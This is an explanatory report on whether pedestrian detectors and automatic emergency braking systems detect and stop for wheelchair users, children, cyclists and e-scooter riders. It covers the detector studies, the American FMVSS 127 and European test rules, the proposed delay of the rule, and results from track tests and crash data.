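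Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 images to test whether software can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, so that automated vehicles can accommodate different passengers. The networks did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones, but these results don't show how well software detects a wheelchair user in the road. *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset for finding rare images in driving recordings, has a wheelchair class that covers both occupied wheelchairs and empty ones on the pavement. That makes sense for a search, but a collision avoidance system needs to distinguish the two.

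No study described here reports a score for people with pushchairs alone, so the evidence on them is even thinner than on wheelchair users.

### E-scooter riders behind obstacles

Apurv and colleagues developed an early method for finding e-scooter riders. It starts with a general person detector, then extends the box around each person left, right and downwards to include the area where a scooter would be. A second network then decides whether the person is riding one. They reported an accuracy above 0.9, but very few of the riders in their images were partly hidden.

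In *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested this method on a harder set of 1,130 images. The images showed 543 e-scooter riders and 587 pedestrians and cyclists, who were between 0 and 99 percent hidden. The team hid the riders by pasting obstacles over the images. The method's accuracy on this set was 0.439.

The team's own version also checks the shape of the box. If the box is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, something is probably hiding the person's legs, so the program extends the box further down to where the scooter should be. This change, together with a newer person detector and a larger second network, raised accuracy to 0.599. Both figures are unimpressive, because a program that found every person in the images and never labelled anyone an e-scooter rider would have scored 0.52.

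Humans couldn't classify many of these images either, since nobody can identify a scooter when 95 percent of the rider is hidden. The design also has a safety advantage that the accuracy figure doesn't reflect: the first step looks for people of any kind, so the car still detects a person when the second network misclassifies a rider. The remaining danger is that the car predicts the rider will move at walking pace, when e-scooters can reach 45 km/h, according to Gilroy and colleagues.

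The components date from 2022 or earlier, and current detectors would probably do better, but data remains scarce. *MicroVision* (2026) introduces an open dataset and a first set of detectors for e-scooters and similar vehicles because its developers still saw a lack of suitable images. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed the previous five years of research, also call e-scooter riders, skateboarders and people with mobility aids "underexplored".

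### Unmodified detectors, adults and children

All the detectors described so far had extra training to recognise the people in the test. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead tested eight publicly available detectors without modifying them and counted the people they missed. This is closer to what a safety regulator would want.

The team used 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. Two annotators judged whether each pedestrian was an adult or a child, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The team included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them from view. A person counted as missed if no "person" box overlapped their labelled box by more than 50 percent. The miss rate is 100 percent minus recall. Mistaking one kind of pedestrian for another can't raise it, because all the people belong to one class.

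| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points. The relative difference was largest for the best detectors. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet, the worst detector, missed them 1.4 times as often. The last four detectors in the table were designed specifically to detect pedestrians.

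At night the average miss rate rose to 38 percent for adults and 63 percent for children, although the figure for children is based on only about 70 of them. On average, the miss rate differed by only 1.2 percentage points between men and women and 0.4 points between people with light and dark skin, and neither difference was statistically significant. At night, however, the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women than for men.

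These numbers don't translate directly into crashes, because a miss is a failure in a single image, and a car captures many images of the same child as it approaches, often with radar or lidar data as well. The eight detectors also aren't commercial products, though Apollo, a self-driving platform, uses detectors from the YOLO family. The comparison between adults and children is more reliable than the rates, because the same detectors were tested on both groups in the same images.

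Li and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to size. Children have smaller bounding boxes in the images, as did the people the detectors missed. An adult in a wheelchair is about as tall as a primary school child, so wheelchair users could be harder to detect for the same reason. The chair also makes the figure wider and changes its outline, which might make detection easier or harder.

The method would work for wheelchair users with hardly any change, since a wheelchair is easier to identify in a picture than a pedestrian's age. It wouldn't need many people. Among 50 wheelchair users, Faster R-CNN would miss two or three if it missed them at the same rate as other adults, and 13 if it missed them at the same rate as children. Argoverse 2, the driving dataset with a separate wheelchair class, may well contain that many wheelchair users. The same test could include people pushing bicycles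 if annotators marked who was pushing one and who was standing nearby.

No published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026 was found, either for standard driving detectors or for vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Two papers comment on open-vocabulary detectors, which can look for any class a user names in words, but their accounts differ. Zhang and colleagues write that one such detector, Grounding DINO, identified rare road users such as people in wheelchairs. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), which describes a system for finding unusual scenes in driving recordings, states that these detectors often mistake wheelchairs for pedestrians or cyclists. It illustrates the point with one image in which a vision-language model correctly recognised a wheelchair user in a traffic lane.

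Both remarks may be true, because a detector can recognise some wheelchair users and mislabel others. One well-chosen image can't show how often either happens. Labelling a wheelchair user "pedestrian" would also be good enough for a car that brakes for pedestrians, so a useful test would have to report separately how many wheelchair users the detector mislabelled and how many it missed.

### The man who travels backwards

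Writers on disability and automated cars often repeat a story from Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In the story, simulated self-driving cars fail to stop for a wheelchair user who moves backwards. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes the wheelchair user but does not mention a simulation.

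Treviranus's friend Adam has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet, looking over his shoulder. He moves faster than most pedestrians and not in a straight line. At junctions, a well-meaning stranger may grab the wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus doubted that machines would interpret his movements any better. She argued that developers "clean" their data by removing unusual cases to find the dominant pattern, and that people with disabilities are often the unusual cases.

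Her account of Adam is first-hand and credible. Her claim about automated cars is a prediction, which she supports with a general argument about machine learning. The article also announces a competition in which universities would set secret tests for machine learning systems from October 2017, but it gives no results. The story about the simulated cars should not count as an experiment, because without a published account of the software, the scenes and the number of runs, it can't show how often such a failure occurs or what caused it.

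Her argument about data has some support, since the nuScenes detection task excludes wheelchairs. But more data of the usual kind would not solve the problem in Adam's case. A network trained on 10,000 wheelchair users rolling forwards would be likely to predict that the next one will go the way he is facing. That prediction is wrong for Adam, and more such examples would only make the network more confident in it. His tracking history would show which way he was going within a second or so, provided that the software kept it and gave it more weight than the direction of his chair.

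## Whom must a car brake for in official tests?

The American standard for pedestrian AEB tests cars with two dummies that represent an average-sized man and a child of six or seven, walking, running or standing upright. It has no test with a cyclist, a wheelchair user, a pushchair or a person pushing a bicycle. European tests add cyclists and, in one programme, motorcyclists.

NHTSA issued the standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), in May 2024. It applies to new cars and light trucks. Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt vehicles with automated driving systems, but the agency refused and expects them to meet the same braking requirements. Manufacturers must comply from September 2029, although NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to give them two more years.

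### A standard that does not define "pedestrian"

FMVSS 127 has 17 definitions of its own, including one for a steel trench plate, but none for a pedestrian. The closest is "pedestrian test mannequin", which NHTSA defines as a device for testing AEB "when approaching pedestrians" and built to specifications in another part of the federal rules.

The gap matters because the standard has two requirements. First, a car must have a system that brakes when a collision with "a pedestrian" is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph). This requirement has no performance test, and NHTSA does not say how much the car must slow down. Second, the car must avoid touching the dummy in a fixed set of track tests.

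A wheelchair user could argue that the general requirement covers her, since state laws such as Arizona's count her as a pedestrian, but this would probably not help her much. A manufacturer could answer that its system does brake for pedestrians, as the tests show. She could not use the standard to prove that the system should also have braked for her.

The standard's definition of AEB refers to "road users", not just pedestrians. Porsche and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to replace the term with "pedestrian" because the proposed tests did not cover cyclists or anyone else. NHTSA kept the wording but explained that it only names possible hazards and adds no requirements. The only people a car must show it can brake for are therefore those the test dummies represent.

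### What the dummies look like

Both dummies have a head, a torso, arms, hands, legs and feet. They wear a long-sleeved black shirt, long blue trousers and black shoes. Their radar echo must fall within the range typical of a person of the same size, seen from the side or from behind. The arms do not move during a test, but the legs swing when the dummy walks or runs.

The swinging legs matter to radar as well as to cameras. Radar measures speed from the change in frequency of the returning wave, and a walker's legs move alternately faster and slower than the torso, so the echo contains a characteristic spread of speeds. Porsche supported moving legs for this reason, calling the effect "micro doppler". A system that looks for this pattern may recognize people on wheels less reliably. A wheelchair user's legs, for example, barely move, and the turning wheels produce a different pattern.

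The standard for pedestrian dummies that NHTSA adopted does not specify skin colour, so NHTSA took the colours from the international standard for cyclist dummies, which covers complexions from very light to very dark. NHTSA's rule does not include any tests with cyclists.

### The pedestrian tests

The car approaches in a straight line at a steady speed, without anyone pressing the brake pedal. The car passes only if it does not touch the dummy. NHTSA does not allow repeat attempts after a failure, though some manufacturers wanted them. NHTSA may choose any car speed within the ranges below.

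| Scenario | Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, 25% overlap | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crosses from the right, 50% overlap | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Runs across from the left, 50% overlap | Adult | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crosses from behind parked cars, 50% overlap | Child | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
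| Stands in the road, facing away | Adult | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walks along the road, away from the car | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Overlap is the share of the car's width that the dummy would have crossed at the moment of impact if the car did not brake. At 50 percent, the dummy would meet the middle of the bonnet. At 25 percent, it has spent less time in front of the car, which makes the test harder.

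The test with the child leaves the software 0.3 seconds to detect the child, classify it and predict its path. The parked cars stand 1 m to the side of the test car's path. If the test car is 1.8 m wide, the child comes into view about 1.9 m from the point of impact and covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h that brakes hard after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs about 15 m to stop, so the software has to trigger the brakes 1.1 seconds before impact.

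In the dark tests, the surrounding light may not exceed 0.2 lux, about as much as a full moon gives, and the car must pass with low beams and again with high beams. These tests are among the most valuable parts of the standard because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. NHTSA expects a car that brakes for pedestrians in near-total darkness to do so on a lit street too.

The tests, however, include a child only in daylight. The public detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children much more often than adults at night, so a mandatory test with a child in the dark would be useful.

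No test resembles the crash in Tempe. FMVSS 127 tests a crossing from the left only in daylight, at no more than 60 km/h, and with a dummy that isn't pushing anything. The standard's general requirement to brake for pedestrians does apply at 71 km/h, the speed of Uber's car, but that is just under its upper limit.

### The tests in which the car must not brake

Two tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 m. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car fails if the automatic system adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever braking the driver applies.

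Neither test involves a person, so a car that braked for everyone standing close to the kerb would pass both. The standard therefore does not discourage manufacturers from responding to people of unusual shape. Manufacturers are cautious for other reasons, mainly because customers dislike needless braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that combining high test speeds with a ban on any contact could make systems too aggressive. Mitsubishi gave the example of a pedestrian who is about to step into the road but stops on seeing the car.

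The timing gives grounds for the worry. NHTSA calculates that a car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.7 g must start doing so 1.2 seconds before the collision would occur. At that moment in the harder crossing test, the dummy is still more than a metre outside the car's path.

### What commenters asked for

NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on the proposal it published in 2023, about 970 of them from individuals. Many of these wrote that children, people with dark skin and people using wheelchairs or other mobility devices were especially vulnerable. The organisations that commented included the Paralyzed Veterans of America, the United Spinal Association, the American Foundation for the Blind and the League of American Bicyclists. NHTSA answered the comments in the preamble, the long explanation that accompanies the rule.

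Many commenters asked for tests with cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA replied that "the state of knowledge is not at the point" where it could include cyclist and motorcyclist dummies. In preliminary tests, it had found problems with the dummies' design and with their effect on the cars under test. The agency was continuing its research and expected to complete a report in 2024.

Some commenters wanted dummies with manual and powered wheelchairs, walkers, motorised scooters or canes. NHTSA answered them separately, saying it saw "a need for more development, research, and testing" of dummies that use mobility aids. It said it would monitor these dummies as others developed and standardised them, and might include them later. NHTSA's reply on cyclists is a better sign of future action than its reply on wheelchairs, because it already had a cyclist dummy, an international standard for that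 dummy and its own test results. For wheelchair users, it mentioned no test results of its own and committed only to monitoring.

NHTSA agreed with commenters that sensors should detect people of every skin colour, and the range of skin colours it adopted for the test dummy reflects this. The range has a limited effect on the tests because the dummy's clothes cover all but its face and hands. NHTSA does not appear to require a test at both ends of the range.

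Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, objected to using the same black shirt and blue trousers throughout. NHTSA answered that it did not know enough to specify other clothing objectively, and encouraged manufacturers to consider people wearing various colours. It also pointed out that commenters had given no data showing that current systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones, though it presented none showing that the systems do detect them.

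Other requests fared no better:

| Request | NHTSA's reply in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A dummy of a small woman | Knows of no standard that specifies one |
| The child dummy in every scenario | Lacks the research to support it |
| Older people who walk more slowly | Knows too little about the full range of pedestrian behaviour |
| Small body movements in the standing dummy | No agreed standard, no experience of testing it |
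| A dummy that gives off body heat | Lacks the research; a possible topic for later |
| Cars that turn at junctions | Lacks the information; turns account for about 5% of pedestrian deaths |

NHTSA turned down most of these requests because the research did not exist. This is a fair reason for not writing a test in 2024, but it does not explain why the research was missing. NHTSA is one of the few bodies with the money and track facilities to do it.

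The agency also stood firm when it thought a group deserved a test. The Alliance wanted to drop the night test with a standing pedestrian, arguing that such crashes make up less than 5 percent of the relevant total. NHTSA noted that this share still amounted to 479 deaths between 2014 and 2021, and kept the test. About 60 deaths a year were thus enough to justify a scenario for which a dummy was already available. More than 1,000 cyclists die on American roads each year, so NHTSA clearly did not exclude them because too few die.

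### European tests

UN Regulation 152 sets the requirements for AEB in cars and vans in the European Union and many other countries. It defines the system as one that detects "an imminent forward collision" and brakes, without naming any road user, so here too the tests determine whom a car must brake for. The original regulation covered vehicles and pedestrians. A later series of amendments added cyclists crossing the road, and the European Union has required braking for both pedestrians and cyclists on all new cars since July 2026.

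The UN regulation is more lenient than FMVSS 127 because it allows some collisions. The pedestrian dummy crosses towards the middle of the car, as in the American test with 50 percent overlap, but in tests at higher speeds the car may hit it at up to 40 km/h. Several manufacturers and suppliers urged NHTSA to align its standard with the UN regulation. Honda proposed a compromise that would allow contact at up to 15 km/h in the faster tests. NHTSA refused, reasoning that hitting a pedestrian is not acceptable when technology can prevent it.

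The European requirement covers more kinds of people but allows some collisions with them, while the American one covers fewer and allows none. The European rule is therefore better for cyclists, and the American rule, once it takes effect, will be better for pedestrians who resemble the test dummy.

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that awards cars up to five stars, goes further than either. Its established dummies are an adult and a child on foot, an adult cyclist and, since 2023, a motorcyclist. It also tests cars that turn across a pedestrian's path, and positions pedestrian dummies to be hit at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the car's width. Manufacturers don't have to take part, but the stars influence sales and most large manufacturers design for them.

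Neither UN Regulation 152 nor Euro NCAP is known to have a test with a wheelchair user, a pushchair or a person pushing a bicycle, although Euro NCAP may have added such tests when it rewrote its protocols for 2026. Suitable dummies seem technically feasible, since Thatcham Research built a motorised one pushing a bicycle when it recreated the Tempe crash. A standard dummy is much harder to make than a one-off, because laboratories in different countries need copies that look the same to cameras and radar, survive repeated impacts and do not damage the cars.

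All three sets of tests also use the same international specifications for a pedestrian dummy. NHTSA chose these specifications partly because the other two sets use them, and sharing them saves manufacturers money. However, a system tuned too closely to one dummy would do well in every official test in Europe and the United States, so testers would not notice the problem.

### The proposed delay and the lawsuit

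On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. Some trade publications reported the change as settled. Land Line's *NHTSA* wrote that major carmakers "now have until" 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* makes the same claim in its headline, but its text describes a notice of proposed rulemaking under which the dates "would shift". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) correctly calls the change a proposal.

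NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. According to the notice, as quoted by Land Line, NHTSA fears that they might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so be barred from selling them. The agency also cites preliminary trials in which model year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds and in low light.

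FenderBender reports that the proposal would also clarify how much speed may vary during a test and add a procedure for checking that the car detects faults in its own system. Neither change would add a new dummy or type of road user to the tests.

In 2024, NHTSA had already extended the lead time to five years, from the three to four it had proposed. The Alliance, Honda, Nissan and Mitsubishi had asked for at least seven. A deadline of September 2031 would fall more than seven years after the standard was published, giving manufacturers roughly the lead time they originally requested.

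NHTSA expected the standard to save 362 lives, including those of 238 pedestrians, over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles. By that estimate, delaying it by two model years would mean up to 476 more pedestrian deaths. The real number would be lower, because many cars will meet the standard before they have to, and NHTSA may have overestimated how well the cars would perform.

The Alliance is also challenging the standard in court. It first asked NHTSA to reconsider, but the agency's revised rule, published in November 2024, left the standard largely unchanged. In January 2025, the Alliance took the matter to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court suspended the case the following month at the government's request, so that the new administration could review the standard. The case was still pending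 when NHTSA announced the proposed delay, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

The Alliance argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. It particularly objects to requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h (62 mph). For pedestrians, that claim is hard to accept, since NHTSA found in 2023 that a Toyota Corolla Hybrid already passed every proposed test. This shows that an ordinary car can meet the requirement, though it doesn't prove that every pickup truck can by 2029. The publicly reported dispute is about how fast and how reliably cars must stop, so a victory for either side wouldn't change the list of people they must stop for.

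### A bill to widen the standard

A bill in Congress, H.R. 7353, would change that list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026) would require AEB to detect and respond to cyclists, motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users. Systems would have to work across "the entire range of colors and complexions" of skin, clothing and protective gear. Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, introduced the bill in February 2026. It is named after a 17-year-old cyclist whom a driver killed in Colorado in 2023.

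The bill defines vulnerable road users as broadly as NHTSA's order on crash reports does, and it names people in wheelchairs. It also covers a child in a pushchair, an e-scooter rider and a person pushing a bicycle, because none of them is inside a car.

The bill would also write the 2029 deadline for the existing standard into law, which would rule out the proposed delay. NHTSA would have 180 days to start work on the wider requirements and two years to finish the rule, and could then give manufacturers up to two more years to comply. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, cars might not have to brake for cyclists and wheelchair users until the middle of 2031.

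The bill's definition is broad, but the bill specifies no test dummies, scenarios or pass marks. NHTSA would have to produce them within two and a half years of the bill becoming law. The agency could plausibly do so for cyclists, given the European tests. For wheelchair users, it might set only a general requirement without a performance test, like the one FMVSS 127 already sets for pedestrians. The bill would then give wheelchair users a clear legal claim that could help them after a crash, but little assurance that the car will stop.

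### Was it right to start with two dummies?

American law favours a narrow rule. A federal safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and state its requirements in objective terms. Manufacturers must be able to find out whether a car complies before they sell it, and they cannot do so if each laboratory builds its own wheelchair dummy. A 2024 standard covering everyone might well have failed in court, and pedestrians would then have lost the protection that was ready.

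NHTSA estimates that the chosen scenarios correspond to 90 percent of fatal crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian. The benefit may also extend to people who do not look like the test dummies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that the evidence does not show that current systems are tuned only to the adult male dummy. Better sensors, faster braking and good performance in the dark should also help wheelchair users, if the software recognises them as people to brake for.

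That condition is the weak point of the argument, because no official test checks it. NHTSA's own case for a mandate weakens the argument further. The agency argued that voluntary measures leave gaps, and that past experience may be a poor guide for pedestrian AEB because the system protects someone other than the buyer's passengers. Both points apply at least as strongly to a wheelchair user in the road. If manufacturers need a legal requirement before they reliably protect an average man on foot, there is little reason to think encouragement will be enough to protect her.

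The 90 percent figure may also seem more complete than it is. NHTSA took its death count from FARS, which codes wheelchair users separately from pedestrians, and the agency does not explain in the preamble how it treated that code. It may therefore have left wheelchair users out of the problem it designed the standard to solve.

NHTSA began its research on pedestrian AEB in 2011, published a draft test procedure in 2019 and issued the standard in 2024. Cars will not have to comply until 2029 at the earliest, 18 years after the work began. Adding a dummy to an existing standard should be much quicker than creating the standard, and most of the preparation for cyclists is done. NHTSA has announced no research programme or date for wheelchair users.

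A narrow first rule was therefore defensible in 2024. NHTSA gave a specific reason for leaving out cyclists, which further work could resolve. Its case for leaving out wheelchair users is weaker, because it is waiting for others to develop and standardise a dummy that manufacturers have little commercial reason to pay for until a test requires it.

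## How do the systems on sale perform on the track and on the road?

Pedestrian AEB in ordinary cars works fairly well by day and unreliably in the dark. American cars with the system have about a quarter fewer crashes with pedestrians than comparable cars without it, but there is no difference on unlit roads. On a test track at night, one 2023 model avoided a dummy in almost every run, while two others hit it in more than four out of five runs. The main crash studies don't report wheelchair users separately, so they can't show whether the systems protect these users.

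### How little "equipped with AEB" guarantees

Nearly every new car, SUV, van and pickup sold in the United States now has some form of AEB. In a 2016 commitment brokered by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and NHTSA, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. They have now done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

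The promise set a low standard. A car had to slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could qualify by approaching the target at 25 mph and hitting it at 15 mph. The target represented another vehicle, so a system that never braked for people could also qualify. IIHS says current systems typically detect pedestrians, partly because it has rated cars on this since 2019. A buyer still learns very little from the words "automatic emergency braking" on a specification sheet.

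### Three cars and four outfits

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested how clothing and street lighting affect these systems at night. They worked for IIHS, which publicised the results in January 2025. They drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road.

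The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips. Light towers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing, IIHS says*. The cars used low beams for all 12 combinations of clothing and lighting. In one extra condition, they used high beams with the dummy in black on an unlit road.

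The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs, the CX-5 in 88 percent and the Forester in 2 percent. The Forester failed to stop completely in one run, which implies about 50 runs per car. The impact speeds in the table are calculated from the speed reductions Kidd and Spivey reported, assuming for simplicity that every run matched the reported figure.

| Car | Dummy's clothing | Light | Speed reduction | Implied impact speed |
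|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V | Black | Low beams, unlit road | 0% | 40 km/h |
| CR-V | Black | High beams, unlit road | 40% | 24 km/h |
| CX-5 | Black | Low beams, unlit road | 30% | 28 km/h |
| CX-5 | Black | High beams, unlit road | 68% | 13 km/h |
| CR-V and CX-5 | Reflective strips | Low beams, any road lighting | 0% | 40 km/h |
| Forester | Any | Any | 100% in all but one run | None |

High beams helped both of the weaker cars. The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so by slowing from 40 to 13 km/h, a drop of about two thirds, the CX-5 loses about 90 percent of its energy.

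The strips instead made the CX-5 and the CR-V slow less. On an unlit road, the CX-5 slowed by 30 percent for a dummy in plain black but not at all for the same dummy with strips. The CR-V didn't slow in either case. With 10 or 20 lux of street lighting, it slowed somewhat for a dummy in black or white but still didn't slow for one with strips.

Size, speed and path stayed the same in these comparisons, so the change in appearance must have stopped the cars from braking. Both cars have a radar as well as a camera, and strips of tape should barely affect a radar echo. Most likely, the camera software no longer classified the dummy as a person, and the cars would not brake on radar data alone. Kidd and Spivey could not confirm this because they did not have access to the software.

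The IIHS researchers had placed reflective strips on the limbs and joints because human drivers easily recognise the moving pattern as a person walking. Motor1's *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* (2025) reported Kidd's suggestion that the moving strips may have confused the sensors. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, so a camera may record a few very bright lines and lose the darker body between them. Training images probably include few people who look like that.

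The Forester's system uses two cameras, which can measure distance by comparing their views, so it may detect a solid object in the road even when the object does not look much like a person. That would fit the results, but so would a better-trained classifier.

IIHS's earlier ratings had shown a smaller difference between the cars. In its night tests, the Forester earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V the second-highest, "advanced", while the CX-5 had no night rating, according to Carrier Management (2025). Those ratings combined several scenarios, so a car could do badly in some and still score well overall. The dummies also always wore black shirts and blue trousers, much like those in NHTSA's standard.

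The study covers three models from one year, at a single speed and in a single scenario. Repeated runs with one car show how consistent that car is, but not how other models would perform. Kidd and Spivey call their work a case study, and its figures of 84 and 88 percent are not estimates for cars in general. They concluded that the hardware may be inadequate, or the software "too brittle" for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. Brittle software is the better explanation for this comparison, because the same hardware slowed the CX-5 for a dummy without strips.

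### What the strips mean for road workers

People who work on roads at night wear reflective strips because their employers or the law require it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, drew attention to roadway workers when the institute announced the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

The dummy had strips like those on a road worker's outfit but lacked the usual bright yellow or orange, as CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems* pointed out. The missing colour probably matters less at night than by day, since fluorescent dyes need the ultraviolet in daylight to glow. However, a yellow vest would also have made the torso paler, which might have made it easier for the camera to detect. Real workers also stand or kneel among cones, barriers and parked trucks, which could make them harder to detect than a lone dummy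 walking across an empty track.

Reflective strips are still worth wearing, because drivers do most of the braking and notice a reflective outfit from much further away than a dark one. But AEB is meant to help when the driver is looking elsewhere, and a worker whose clothing stops it from working loses that protection. Carmakers can fix the problem by training and testing their software with reflective clothing, but FMVSS 127 doesn't require them to.

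### NHTSA's trials and older track tests

NHTSA has published little of its newer evidence on speed and darkness, which comes from the model year 2025 cars that struggled in its preliminary trials. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* does not give the number of cars, runs or collisions, or separate tests with pedestrian dummies from tests with a vehicle ahead. The failures could be slight touches at walking pace or impacts at full speed. Both count as failures under a rule that forbids any contact, but the harm to a pedestrian would differ greatly. NHTSA has asked the public for performance data, including data on unnecessary braking, so better figures may follow.

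American buyers have also had to wait for official ratings, because NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its consumer ratings by a year, to model year 2027. The agency has since announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met its new pedestrian criteria. Those criteria appear to concern how badly the front of a car injures someone it hits, in which case a car could meet them without braking.

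Older tests show that darkness has been a problem for years. In 2019, AAA tested four cars with pedestrian AEB. In daylight at 20 mph (32 km/h), they avoided a crossing adult in 40 percent of runs and hit a child who emerged from between parked cars in 89 percent. AAA found the systems ineffective at night. IIHS later tested eight small SUVs in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, IIHS lists systems that use one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. Performance generally fell in the dark, though IIHS treated the radar-only Volkswagen Taos separately. Radar doesn't need light, but on its own it is poor at telling a person from other objects.

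In 2022, AAA also used a cyclist dummy to test three cars with their driver-assistance systems switched on. None hit the dummy when it was moving ahead of them in the same direction. When it crossed their path, two cars avoided it in every run, but a 2021 Subaru Forester hit it in all five. Subaru has since updated the system, so the result may not apply to the 2023 Forester that did so well with a pedestrian dummy. Still, the result shows that a car that is good at avoiding one kind of person isn't necessarily good at avoiding another.

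None of these AAA and IIHS tests used a wheelchair, an e-scooter or a pushed bicycle, so Thatcham Research's reconstruction of the Tempe crash is unusually useful, even though it covered only one model of car.

### Crash rates by day and by night

Track tests show what a system can do in chosen conditions. Researchers find out whether it prevents crashes by comparing the real-world crash rates of cars with and without it.

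Jessica Cicchino of IIHS published the best-known estimate in 2022. She compared police-reported pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models from 2017 to 2020 on which the system was optional or was added partway through production. This keeps most features of the car constant, but the drivers may still differ. People who pay extra for a safety system could be more careful, and statistical adjustment can't entirely rule that out.

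Cars with the system had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes of all severities, and about 30 percent fewer that caused an injury. The reduction was around a third both in daylight and on lit roads in the dark. Cicchino found no clear benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

Kidd and Spivey summarise her result as a benefit "during the day but not at night", whereas IIHS describes the effect as negligible "on dark roads". The second wording is closer to her findings, and the choice makes a large difference to how many deaths the systems could prevent. If they prevent 32 percent of deaths by day and none of the 77 percent that happen in the dark, the overall effect is:

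0.23 × 32% ≈ 7% fewer deaths

If half of the night-time deaths occur on lit roads, and the systems prevent 33 percent of those, the total is:

0.23 × 32% + 0.385 × 33% ≈ 20% fewer deaths

Both figures assume that a system prevents deaths at the same rate as crashes. It may prevent a larger share of deaths, because slowing the car can save a life even when the crash still happens, or a smaller share, because many deaths happen at speeds where Cicchino found no benefit. A 27 percent reduction in crashes therefore does not translate into 27 percent fewer deaths. The road also affects how well the systems work, which is partly why IIHS's *Designers must make vehicles safe for everyone, not just drivers and passengers* recommends lower speeds and better lighting.

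A much larger study, covering 98 million vehicles, found a smaller effect. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9 percent. PARTS does not know how far each car has travelled, so it compares the number of these crashes with the number of crashes that AEB cannot influence, mainly those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. For example, if cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it have 91, the estimated reduction is 9 percent.

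PARTS grouped cyclists and other non-motorists with pedestrians, and many of the systems were not designed to respond to cyclists. This explains at most part of the gap. If cyclists made up a third of the crashes and the systems prevented none of those, a 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes would still give an 18 percent reduction overall. The remaining difference may come from the mix of cars and states, or from the choice of measure. A reduction of somewhere between a tenth and a quarter is a fairer summary than 27 percent.

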